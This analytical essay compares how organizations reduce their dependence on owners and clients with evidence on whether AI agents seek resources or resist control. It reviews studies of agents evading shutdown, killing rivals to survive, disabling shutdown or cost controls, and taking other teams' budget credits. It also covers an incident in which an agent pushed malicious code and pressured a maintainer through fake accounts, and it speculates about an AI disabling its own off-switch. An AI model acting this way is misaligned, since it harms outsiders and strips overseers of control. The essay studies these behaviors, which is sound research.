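Managers of large American companies in the 1960s had much freedom from their owners, because thousands of shareholders each held a small stake and few had much reason to study what the managers were doing. Many managers used this freedom to diversify. Davis and Cobb explain that antitrust law pushed them to do this by making it difficult to buy a competitor or supplier, which left buying unrelated businesses as the main way to grow.

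A company that diversifies depends less on any one customer, but it may also become a takeover target. Suppose a company owns a bicycle business worth $40 million, a bakery worth $30 million and a hotel chain worth $50 million. Separately, the businesses are worth $120 million, but investors think the managers run the combination badly and value all its shares at only $90 million. A buyer can offer the shareholders $108 million, a premium of 20%, and they can accept even if the managers object. The buyer can then sell the three businesses for $120 million, making a profit of $12 million before the costs of the deal.

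Many diversified companies were taken over and broken up in the 1980s, when takeovers affected nearly a third of the 1980 Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. The government had relaxed antitrust enforcement, which made it easier to sell each part to a company in the same industry. ITT, which had bought the car rental company, the hotels and the bakery, spent two decades selling and spinning off businesses before a hotel company bought what remained in 1997.

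*Industrial De-diversification and Its Consequences for Productivity* found that the average number of industries in which a firm operated fell by 14% in the second half of the 1980s, while the share of firms in a single industry rose by 54%. It also found that factories were less productive when their parent company was active in more industries, even among parents with the same number of factories. If diversification was lowering productivity, the buyers were correcting a real mistake. But investors had often welcomed diversifying purchases in the 1960s, so the correction was not simply a matter of owners catching managers who had deceived them. In 1992 more than two thirds of the Fortune 500 were still active in at least five lines of business, narrowly defined. Sprawling conglomerates, however, have nearly disappeared. Fridson (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of the Conglomerates*, counted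 only two industrial conglomerates in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, one of which was splitting into three.

Outsourcing then spread, which is hard to explain with resource dependence theory. A company that closes its own parts factory and buys parts from outsiders becomes more dependent on them. If managers always preferred autonomy, so many of them probably would not have chosen this. One explanation is that shareholders wanted outsourcing and managers no longer felt safe refusing. If so, managers may have valued autonomy as much as ever but deferred to the owners.

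Reducing one dependence therefore did little to protect managers from the people with authority over them, and sometimes left them more exposed. Owners had hardly used their authority for decades, yet it still worked once a buyer appeared who could combine their shares. An operator's right to switch off an AI system could also go unused for years and still be effective. But managers could remove the shareholders' right to sell only by persuading politicians to change the law, as the Michigan real estate company did. An AI system with access to its own controls might more easily remove its operator's ability to switch it off.

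Size hasn't reliably protected organizations either. General Motors had 335,000 employees in 2005, when Google had fewer than 6,000, but by early 2009 investors valued GM at $2.25 billion and Google at over $100 billion. Davis and Cobb point out that a company can become too big for the government to let it fail, which helped several large American banks. The government also rescued GM in 2009 but became its majority owner, so GM, like the East India Company, survived by accepting more state control.

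### Clients who leave

Trading partners have no authority over an organization, but they can react when it gains power over them. Research on resource dependence usually treats power as fixed by who needs whom, and takes little account of how partners respond. In *Resource dependence dynamics*, Rogan and Greve (2015) studied mergers between advertising agencies that shared clients, and found that these clients tended to withdraw after the merger. Clients' reactions depended on their alternatives and on the value and history of the relationship.

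Suppose the bicycle firm divides its advertising equally between two agencies. If one raises its prices, the firm can threaten to move its work to the other. If the agencies merge, one company has all the firm's advertising, and the firm can no longer make that threat. It can do so again if it gives half the work to a third agency. The merged agency then has no more of the firm's business than each agency had before, so it has gained nothing with this client by merging.

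Emerson predicted reactions of this kind. He argued that an unbalanced relationship is unstable because the stronger party is tempted to use its power, which leads the weaker party to look for ways to restore the balance. The bicycle firm uses one of his four methods when it finds another agency, and a second when it decides it can manage with less advertising.

In *Picking a (poor) partner*, Rogan and Sorenson used data on the global advertising industry from 1995 to 2003. They found that the more clients two agencies shared, the more likely one was to buy the other. But mergers between agencies with many shared clients did worse, because they lost clients and sold less to those who stayed. Agencies don't seem to have anticipated these losses very well. Greve, in *How Shared Interests Can Break Mergers*, suggests that a client may see such a merger as an attempt to gain power over it. He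 also gives a reason unrelated to power, which is that agencies with the same clients have less new to offer each other, and this can hold back innovation. The losses are therefore only partly evidence that clients resisted, and we can't tell how large that part is.

The advertising clients could leave because there were plenty of other agencies. Emerson also described how a weaker party that can't easily leave may change what it values so that the stronger party's demands hurt less, which he called cost reduction. A firm that can't replace its agency might decide that it never cared much about the style of its advertisements. The relationship becomes more comfortable, but the firm is just as dependent and remains exposed to the next demand. So an imbalance of power doesn't always provoke resistance. If people came to rely on an AI system that was hard to replace, they might get used to its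 growing influence instead of objecting to it.

### Organizations that stop needing people

Most of the ways outsiders restrain organizations depend on the organizations needing something from them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could remove much of this need without any AI system seeking power. They don't present this as a test of resource dependence theory, but their argument is easy to restate in Emerson's terms. If people's power over firms and governments equals those organizations' dependence on people, that power will shrink as the dependence does, even if no law changes.

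Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. The first is deliberate control, such as voting, strikes and boycotts. The second, which they think is easy to overlook because it has always been there, is that economies and governments need human labor and thought to function. A shop sells coffee to ordinary people because they can pay for it, and most of them can pay because somebody needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues put labor's share of American GDP at around 60%, where it had stayed for over a century, and consumer spending's share at around 70%.

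Governments have similarly depended on people for taxes, administration and military service. Kulveit and colleagues follow historians who think this dependence led states to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders. The rebellion that ended the East India Company's rule began in 1857 among its own Indian soldiers. The Company would not have faced this risk with an army of machines that always obeyed.

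AI would weaken these ties if it became a better and cheaper substitute for people in nearly every kind of work. A firm that kept human staff would lose business to one that didn't, and a government that relied on people for its defense would fear falling behind its rivals. This could happen without a conspiracy, even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. If the bicycle firm replaced its designers just to save money, it would also lose the people who might go on strike or object to a dangerous brake, and so gain autonomy from them without meaning to.

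Motives matter much less to Kulveit and colleagues' argument than to the comparison between organizations and power-seeking AI. Evidence that companies mostly try to cut costs would weaken the comparison but strengthen the argument, which requires nothing more of companies.

A government's dependence on its people's taxes gives them bargaining power. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on people's work and spending. If a quarter of the population stopped working in protest, the government would lose $20 billion a year, so it should be willing to make a concession that costs $10 billion. Now suppose AI companies do most of the work and pay most of the taxes, so that only $20 billion comes from the population. The same protest would cost the government $5 billion a year, and it would do better to refuse the concession and wait out the protest.

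Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than ever, through benefits or shares in companies, but have less and less say over the economy and government. In absolute disempowerment, which is much worse but requires more to go wrong, people would struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy.

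### What oil states show

Some governments already depend less on their people than others do. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beblawi and Luciani's 1987 work on "rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue. According to this work, citizens who pay little tax have less reason to take part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the military and the elite loyal. If AI companies became the main source of taxes, that revenue might have the same effects.

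The comparison is a good one because it concerns the mechanism itself and not merely a similar pattern, but it is open to doubt. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, presumably because it already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil. Most rich countries are in a similar position with AI, which is somewhat reassuring. Causation could also run the other way, since a government that governs badly may do little to encourage other industries and end up living on oil. And oil states haven't escaped outside control altogether, since they need foreign buyers and often foreign engineers. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would likewise need those companies, and their owners might gain the influence that everyone else had lost.

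The East India Company is a harder case for the argument. It depended heavily on taxes from Bengal's farmers, yet they had almost no influence over it, even during a famine. Dependence gives people power only if they can withhold what the other side needs, and it is hard to withhold taxes from someone with an army. Slaves and serfs were in the same position. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies which needed people often treated them appallingly, and claim only that this need limited the mistreatment, because a system that failed to keep people alive would eventually collapse. The Company did nearly go bankrupt soon after the famine, which fits this claim. But a limit that takes effect only after a famine is a poor safeguard, and losing it would matter less than losing the right to vote.

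### Whether people could keep control without being needed

Many people have influence without doing anything that organizations need. Retired people do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend a great deal on them. The shareholders who sold their companies in the 1980s did not have to work there to have influence, because they had a legal right to sell that courts would enforce. Perhaps everyone could have a similar claim on an economy run by AI by owning part of it.

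This is probably the best objection to the argument, but it assumes that the government continues to enforce such rights. Retired people vote alongside workers who expect to retire, and shareholders rely on courts that everyone else also needs. Nobody knows how well the government would protect these rights if it needed hardly anyone's cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about redistribution. If the state taxes AI companies and gives the money to citizens, people no longer starve, but power shifts toward the state because they now depend on it for their income and it depends less on them.

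People might also notice what was happening and stop it, as the advertising clients did when their agencies merged. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each group would be under pressure not to act. A firm that stopped using AI would lose customers, and a country that did so would fear its rivals. Companies that profited from AI could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. These pressures would make resistance difficult, but not necessarily futile. Governments eventually restricted tobacco, and Parliament restrained the East India Company even though many people had been making money from it. But both efforts took a long time, and the people who acted still had the ordinary means of control that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken.

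*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption, which it finds in several accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues', that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. There is some reason to doubt this. If wages collapsed, so would much of the consumer spending that pays for AI, and while elections still counted, angry voters could elect governments that halted its development. Kulveit and colleagues have a partial answer, that the economy could come to serve the demand of AI-run businesses instead. But during the transition, the companies building AI would still need customers with money to spend.

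## Whether AI systems try to reduce dependence

An AI agent might reserve spare computers for security, for convenience or because it imitates people, so a report that some model took extra computing power tells us little by itself. Such behavior would be good evidence that AI systems try to reduce their dependence if it met four criteria:

1. Nobody tells the system to do it.
2. The system does it under different assigned goals.
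3. It gives up some task performance to do it.
4. It aims at whoever controls what it needs.

An agent that protects itself because a researcher told it to shows only that it is able to protect itself. An agent that seeks computing power only while searching for battery materials may have picked up the habit from that kind of work. Instrumental convergence predicts that an agent planning train timetables would seek computing power too. It also matters whom the agent depends on, because dependence in Emerson's sense is always on somebody. If the battery agent takes computers from a neighboring research group, it gains computing power but still depends on its operator, who can switch all of it off.

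The amount of performance an agent gives up for security shows how much it values security. Suppose the battery agent has ten days of computing and could spend one of them arranging a second supplier that never fails. If there is a 20% chance that the operator withdraws the computers before the search begins, the agent can expect 8 days of searching without the second supplier and 9 with it, so it should give up the day. If the chance is only 5%, it can expect 9.5 days without the second supplier and still only 9 with it, so it should not. An experimenter could vary the risk to see whether the agent gave up the day only when doing so increased its expected searching time.

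Acquiring a resource to finish one task is weaker evidence. An agent that takes extra computers because it needs them to finish tonight's job is like the bicycle firm paying for an express delivery of gears. Both get what they need and remain as dependent as before. This is still some evidence, because the convergence argument requires agents that notice what would help them and act on it. But the agent has no reason to keep the computers once the job is done, and its operator could prevent the problem by supplying enough of them.

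None of the researchers discussed below designed a test around all four criteria.

### What models write when asked

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their 76 test questions, called InstrumentalEval, cover six kinds of behavior, including a model evading shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people. The model only writes an answer, and another model scores how clearly the answer shows the behavior.

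In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) put the same questions to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers released copies from successive stages of training. After the model was trained on example answers, the judge found instrumental behavior in 25% of its responses. The rate rose to 38% after training on preferred answers and to 46% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% in the final version. For a larger model in the same family, the rate was 36% after training on example answers and 22% in the final version.

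This counts against the idea that rewarding a model for results always makes it more inclined to seek power. But the rewards came from problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and Alparslan and colleagues point out that getting a sum right gives a model little reason to acquire resources or survive. They also acknowledge that training may have made the model less likely to express power-seeking reasoning without removing it.

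The judging is a serious weakness. The main judge was GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and a second judge from Google agreed with it on 69% of answers on average. At most stages, a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with GPT-4o exactly as often. In the final version, for example, GPT-4o found instrumental behavior in 9 of the 76 answers and none in the other 67, and the two judges agreed on 67 answers. The second judge may have found almost no instrumental behavior at any stage.

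Many of the questions also prompt the behavior. In one, the model is organizing a climate conference that influential skeptics plan to attend, and is asked about steps "that humans may not immediately notice". A model that suggests such steps is partly doing what it was asked. Alparslan and colleagues found that the wording explained only about 15% of the variation in scores and could not account for the decline. This supports the comparison between versions, but it doesn't show how many of the answers the model would have given without the hints.

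### Agents that can starve

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) gave agents something closer to a real need. It adapted Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which agents compete for resources on a grid. In the adapted version, an agent uses energy at every step and dies when it runs out. It can collect more energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbor and take its energy. The paper tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Nobody told the agents to survive, although the instructions explained how they could die and listed killing as an option.

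In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and nothing to collect anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model. GPT-4o may therefore have attacked in just five trials. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 attacked no more often than the small models.

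These agents had no assigned goal, so survival could not have been a means to one. The victim was a rival in the same position, not a supplier, and killing it gave the attacker only enough energy to sit still for about 20 more steps.

A different test examined whether agents would carry out a task that threatened their survival. Masumori and Ikegami told the agents to collect a treasure within 20 steps. The route was safe in one version, but in the other it crossed a poison zone that would soon kill any agent that entered. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both versions.

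Some models clearly gave up task performance to stay alive, which isn't quite what instrumental convergence predicts. Omohundro's robot protects itself only so that it can play chess. Similarly, an agent that cared only about the treasure should have crossed the poison if it expected to get there before dying. The models that turned back may have doubted that they would make it, or they may have valued survival above the task rather than as a means to it.

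The models also differed in how much energy they sought when it was plentiful. GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had enough and the population limit stopped them from reproducing, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. So not all the agents kept acquiring energy without limit, even though they needed it to survive.

### Agents that run a business

A simulated business is the nearest equivalent to the bicycle firm, because its suppliers can be unreliable. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model runs a vending machine over a long period and orders its stock from vendors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, did this well in its best run. In its shortest run, it failed to get products into the machine, looked for a support team that did not exist, announced that it was closing the business, and then complained about fees charged after the closure. The model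 was so confused that this run is poor evidence about its motives, although an agent with a strong drive to keep going would probably not have closed its business.

*AutoVend* (2026) is a newer and harder test in which models manage a network of vending machines. The machines share a warehouse, and the business pays for each restocking visit. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a simple set of inventory rules.

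Both tests measure how well a model runs a business. Good managers keep spare stock and look for second suppliers, so an agent that does the same may just be managing well. An agent with a warehouse full of drinks may simply have ordered badly. A researcher could adapt either test to measure dependence by making one supplier cheap but liable to refuse orders, then measuring how much profit the agent gave up to avoid relying on it. Repeating the test with an agent that runs a charity's food bank would show whether this behavior depends on the assigned goal.

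### Shortcuts at work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports the most informative recent experiment. Ten models were given seven ordinary office and computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. In one job, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget is short. The agent can either cut back and ask for more money, or take credits from another team without finance department approval. In another, a cost-control system is about to end a long computation. The agent can either save its work and request an extension, or disable the system.

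Each model attempted every job three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 attempts. Software checked what the agents had done, so the main results did not depend on a judge's interpretation of what the agents wrote. The prompts did not mention the shortcuts.

The agents took the shortcut in 86 attempts, or 5.1%. Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Comparing versions of the same jobs shows what made a difference:

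| Change to the job | Compared with | Change in the shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|
| The official route is blocked | The ordinary version | +15.7 points |
| The rules permit the shortcut | The ordinary version | +6.2 points |
| The rules are vague | The ordinary version | +4.8 points |
| Success is critical | The ordinary version | No change |
| The permitted shortcut is useless for the job | The permitted, useful shortcut | −7.6 points |

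In the ordinary version, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 attempts, and in 37 when the official route was blocked. When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it about 8% of the time if it was useful and about 0.5% if it was useless. The agents were evidently responding to whether the shortcut would help, and the convergence argument requires this kind of reasoning.

The same result is evidence against a general drive to acquire resources. An agent with that drive would have a reason to get more money or computing power for the future, even when its current job didn't need it. But these jobs were short, so the agents had little future to prepare for, and a long-running agent might behave differently.

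The steps the agents took also suggest that they were trying to finish the job. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that the agent had tried the official route first in 74 of the 86 cases. In one version of the budget job, GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, cut back its services but was still 500 credits short, so it took them from another team. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. In a small follow-up with the official route blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts. That fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers gave them an approved way to report that they were stuck, which an agent seeking independence would have had little reason to use.

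Some shortcuts did work against the people who controlled the machines. Three jobs produced 73 of the 86 cases, and in two of those jobs the shortcut was to tamper with maintenance or shutdown controls. In the third, it was to take another team's credits, which didn't reduce the control that the people in charge had over the agent.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also compare their results with earlier work. In 2025, researchers reported that models often sabotaged attempts to shut them down, but later analysis traced much of this to ambiguous instructions. A 2026 study by Mia Hopman and colleagues looked for self-preservation and resource acquisition in realistic settings. It also found low rates of these behaviors, and the rates changed greatly when prompts encouraged the model to act on its own initiative.

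### The attack on a software project

A more alarming case happened by accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set agents the task of retrieving protected data from a simulated network. It ran the task 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

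AISI ran the agents under unusual conditions. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and it had not told them to leave outsiders alone. Errors in the task prompt also led some agents to believe that they could not succeed within the intended limits. AISI does not think these errors fully explain what happened, because some agents acted the same way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

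Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The only other run with such actions was one of AISI's 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI explains the agent's behavior as an attempt to complete its assigned task, and most of the details support this. AISI controlled the computers the agents ran on, yet no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. The maintainer could grant the code approval the agent was seeking but could not switch the agent off.

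An agent left accounts and public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. This is harder to classify because the accounts and messages outlasted the run that produced them, as a stockpile would, but still served the same challenge. They don't show that the agent wanted resources for anything else.

AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so mistakenly believing the targets were simulated can't fully explain the attacks. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and AISI reported in September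 2026 that GPT-6 Astra attacked in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

More than one model therefore has this problem, but all the evidence comes from one kind of task. Anthropic identified a similar fault in separate incidents involving its models and called it "recklessness", meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. A reckless agent could do as much damage as one that wanted power, but it would have no reason to act against its operator unless the operator was keeping it from finishing the task. The operator didn't do that in AISI's challenge, so the challenge can't show what Mythos 5 would have done if finishing had required computers that AISI refused to supply.

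### The results against the four criteria

| Test | Nobody told it to | Different goals | Gave up performance | Aimed at whoever controls what it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstrumentalEval | Partly: many questions hint at the behavior | Partly: goals vary, but so does the behavior | Not tested | Partly: some questions concern shutdown |
| Sugarscape without energy | Partly: the instructions list killing as an option | No: no assigned goal | Not tested | No: a rival |
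| Sugarscape with poison | Yes | No: one task | Yes, in several models | No: nobody controls the poison |
| *Vending-Bench* and *AutoVend* | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| *Instrumental Choices* | Yes | Partly: seven jobs, but three produced most cases | No: shortcuts helped with the job | Partly: some disabled shutdown controls |
| AISI incident | Yes | No: one kind of challenge | No: the attack served the task | Partly: the maintainer could refuse the code but not stop the agent |

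The entries are judgments, and some could reasonably be different. The seven office jobs, for example, could be counted as seven different goals. Even so, no test meets all four criteria, and the poison test is the only one in which agents clearly sacrificed performance. It is also the test in which survival is hardest to explain as a means to the assigned goal.

The table can't show that current models lack the tendency, because half of its performance entries come from tests that could not have detected a sacrifice in performance. *Instrumental Choices* comes closest to evidence against the tendency, because its agents could have taken a permitted but useless shortcut and almost never did.

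### Whether models are imitating people

Masumori and Ikegami think their agents learned to value survival from human writing. People evolved to survive, and their writing about decisions, resources and other people is full of reasoning about survival. Models could learn managers' habits from business histories in the same way. When GLM-5.1 took the other team's credits, it explained, as a hurried manager might, that finance would reconcile the transfer later.

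One of the Sugarscape results seems to support this explanation. Masumori and Ikegami repeated the no-energy test with an added sentence telling each agent it was a player in a simulation game. The rules didn't change, so killing was as useful as before. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50% to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's original aggression may have reflected a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic play. But a model that imitates text should also behave differently when the text appears to be about something else. If there were six trials of each version, chance would produce a gap as large as GPT-4o's about 8% of the time, so the result only weakly supports either reading.

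The office experiment does not rule out imitation. People seldom break into a budget they have no use for, so a model that imitates sensible people would also take shortcuts mainly when they help. At most, the experiment is evidence against a simpler kind of imitation, in which a model repeats a familiar story and might take the credits whether or not it needs them.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need situations in which copying people would lead to a different action from the one most useful for the agent's goal. The poison test comes fairly close. Most people would refuse to die for a treasure, but an agent that wanted only the treasure might agree to, and some models accepted while others refused. A cleaner test could make access to an essential resource depend on invented rules that nobody has written about. If agents with different goals still worked out who controlled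 the resource and found a way around them, imitation would be a poor explanation.

Training offers another test. A model learns to imitate mainly by predicting text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for results. If reinforcement learning on long projects where spare computers help made models more likely to secure them, that would favor the instrumental explanation. OLMo-3's training doesn't provide this test, because spare computers don't help with the kind of problem it was rewarded for solving.

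Imitated behavior can still do harm, and the team loses its credits even if the agent was copying a manager. But imitation would change how much AI behavior adds to the evidence from organizations. Suppose you start with a probability of 50% that capable agents in general tend to reduce their dependence, and you think the record of organizations is twice as likely if they do as if they don't. Your probability should rise to two thirds. If AI agents then showed the same pattern independently, and you gave this equal weight, it should rise to 80%. If they had learned the pattern from books about companies, it should stay at two thirds, because their behavior would only repeat evidence you had already counted.
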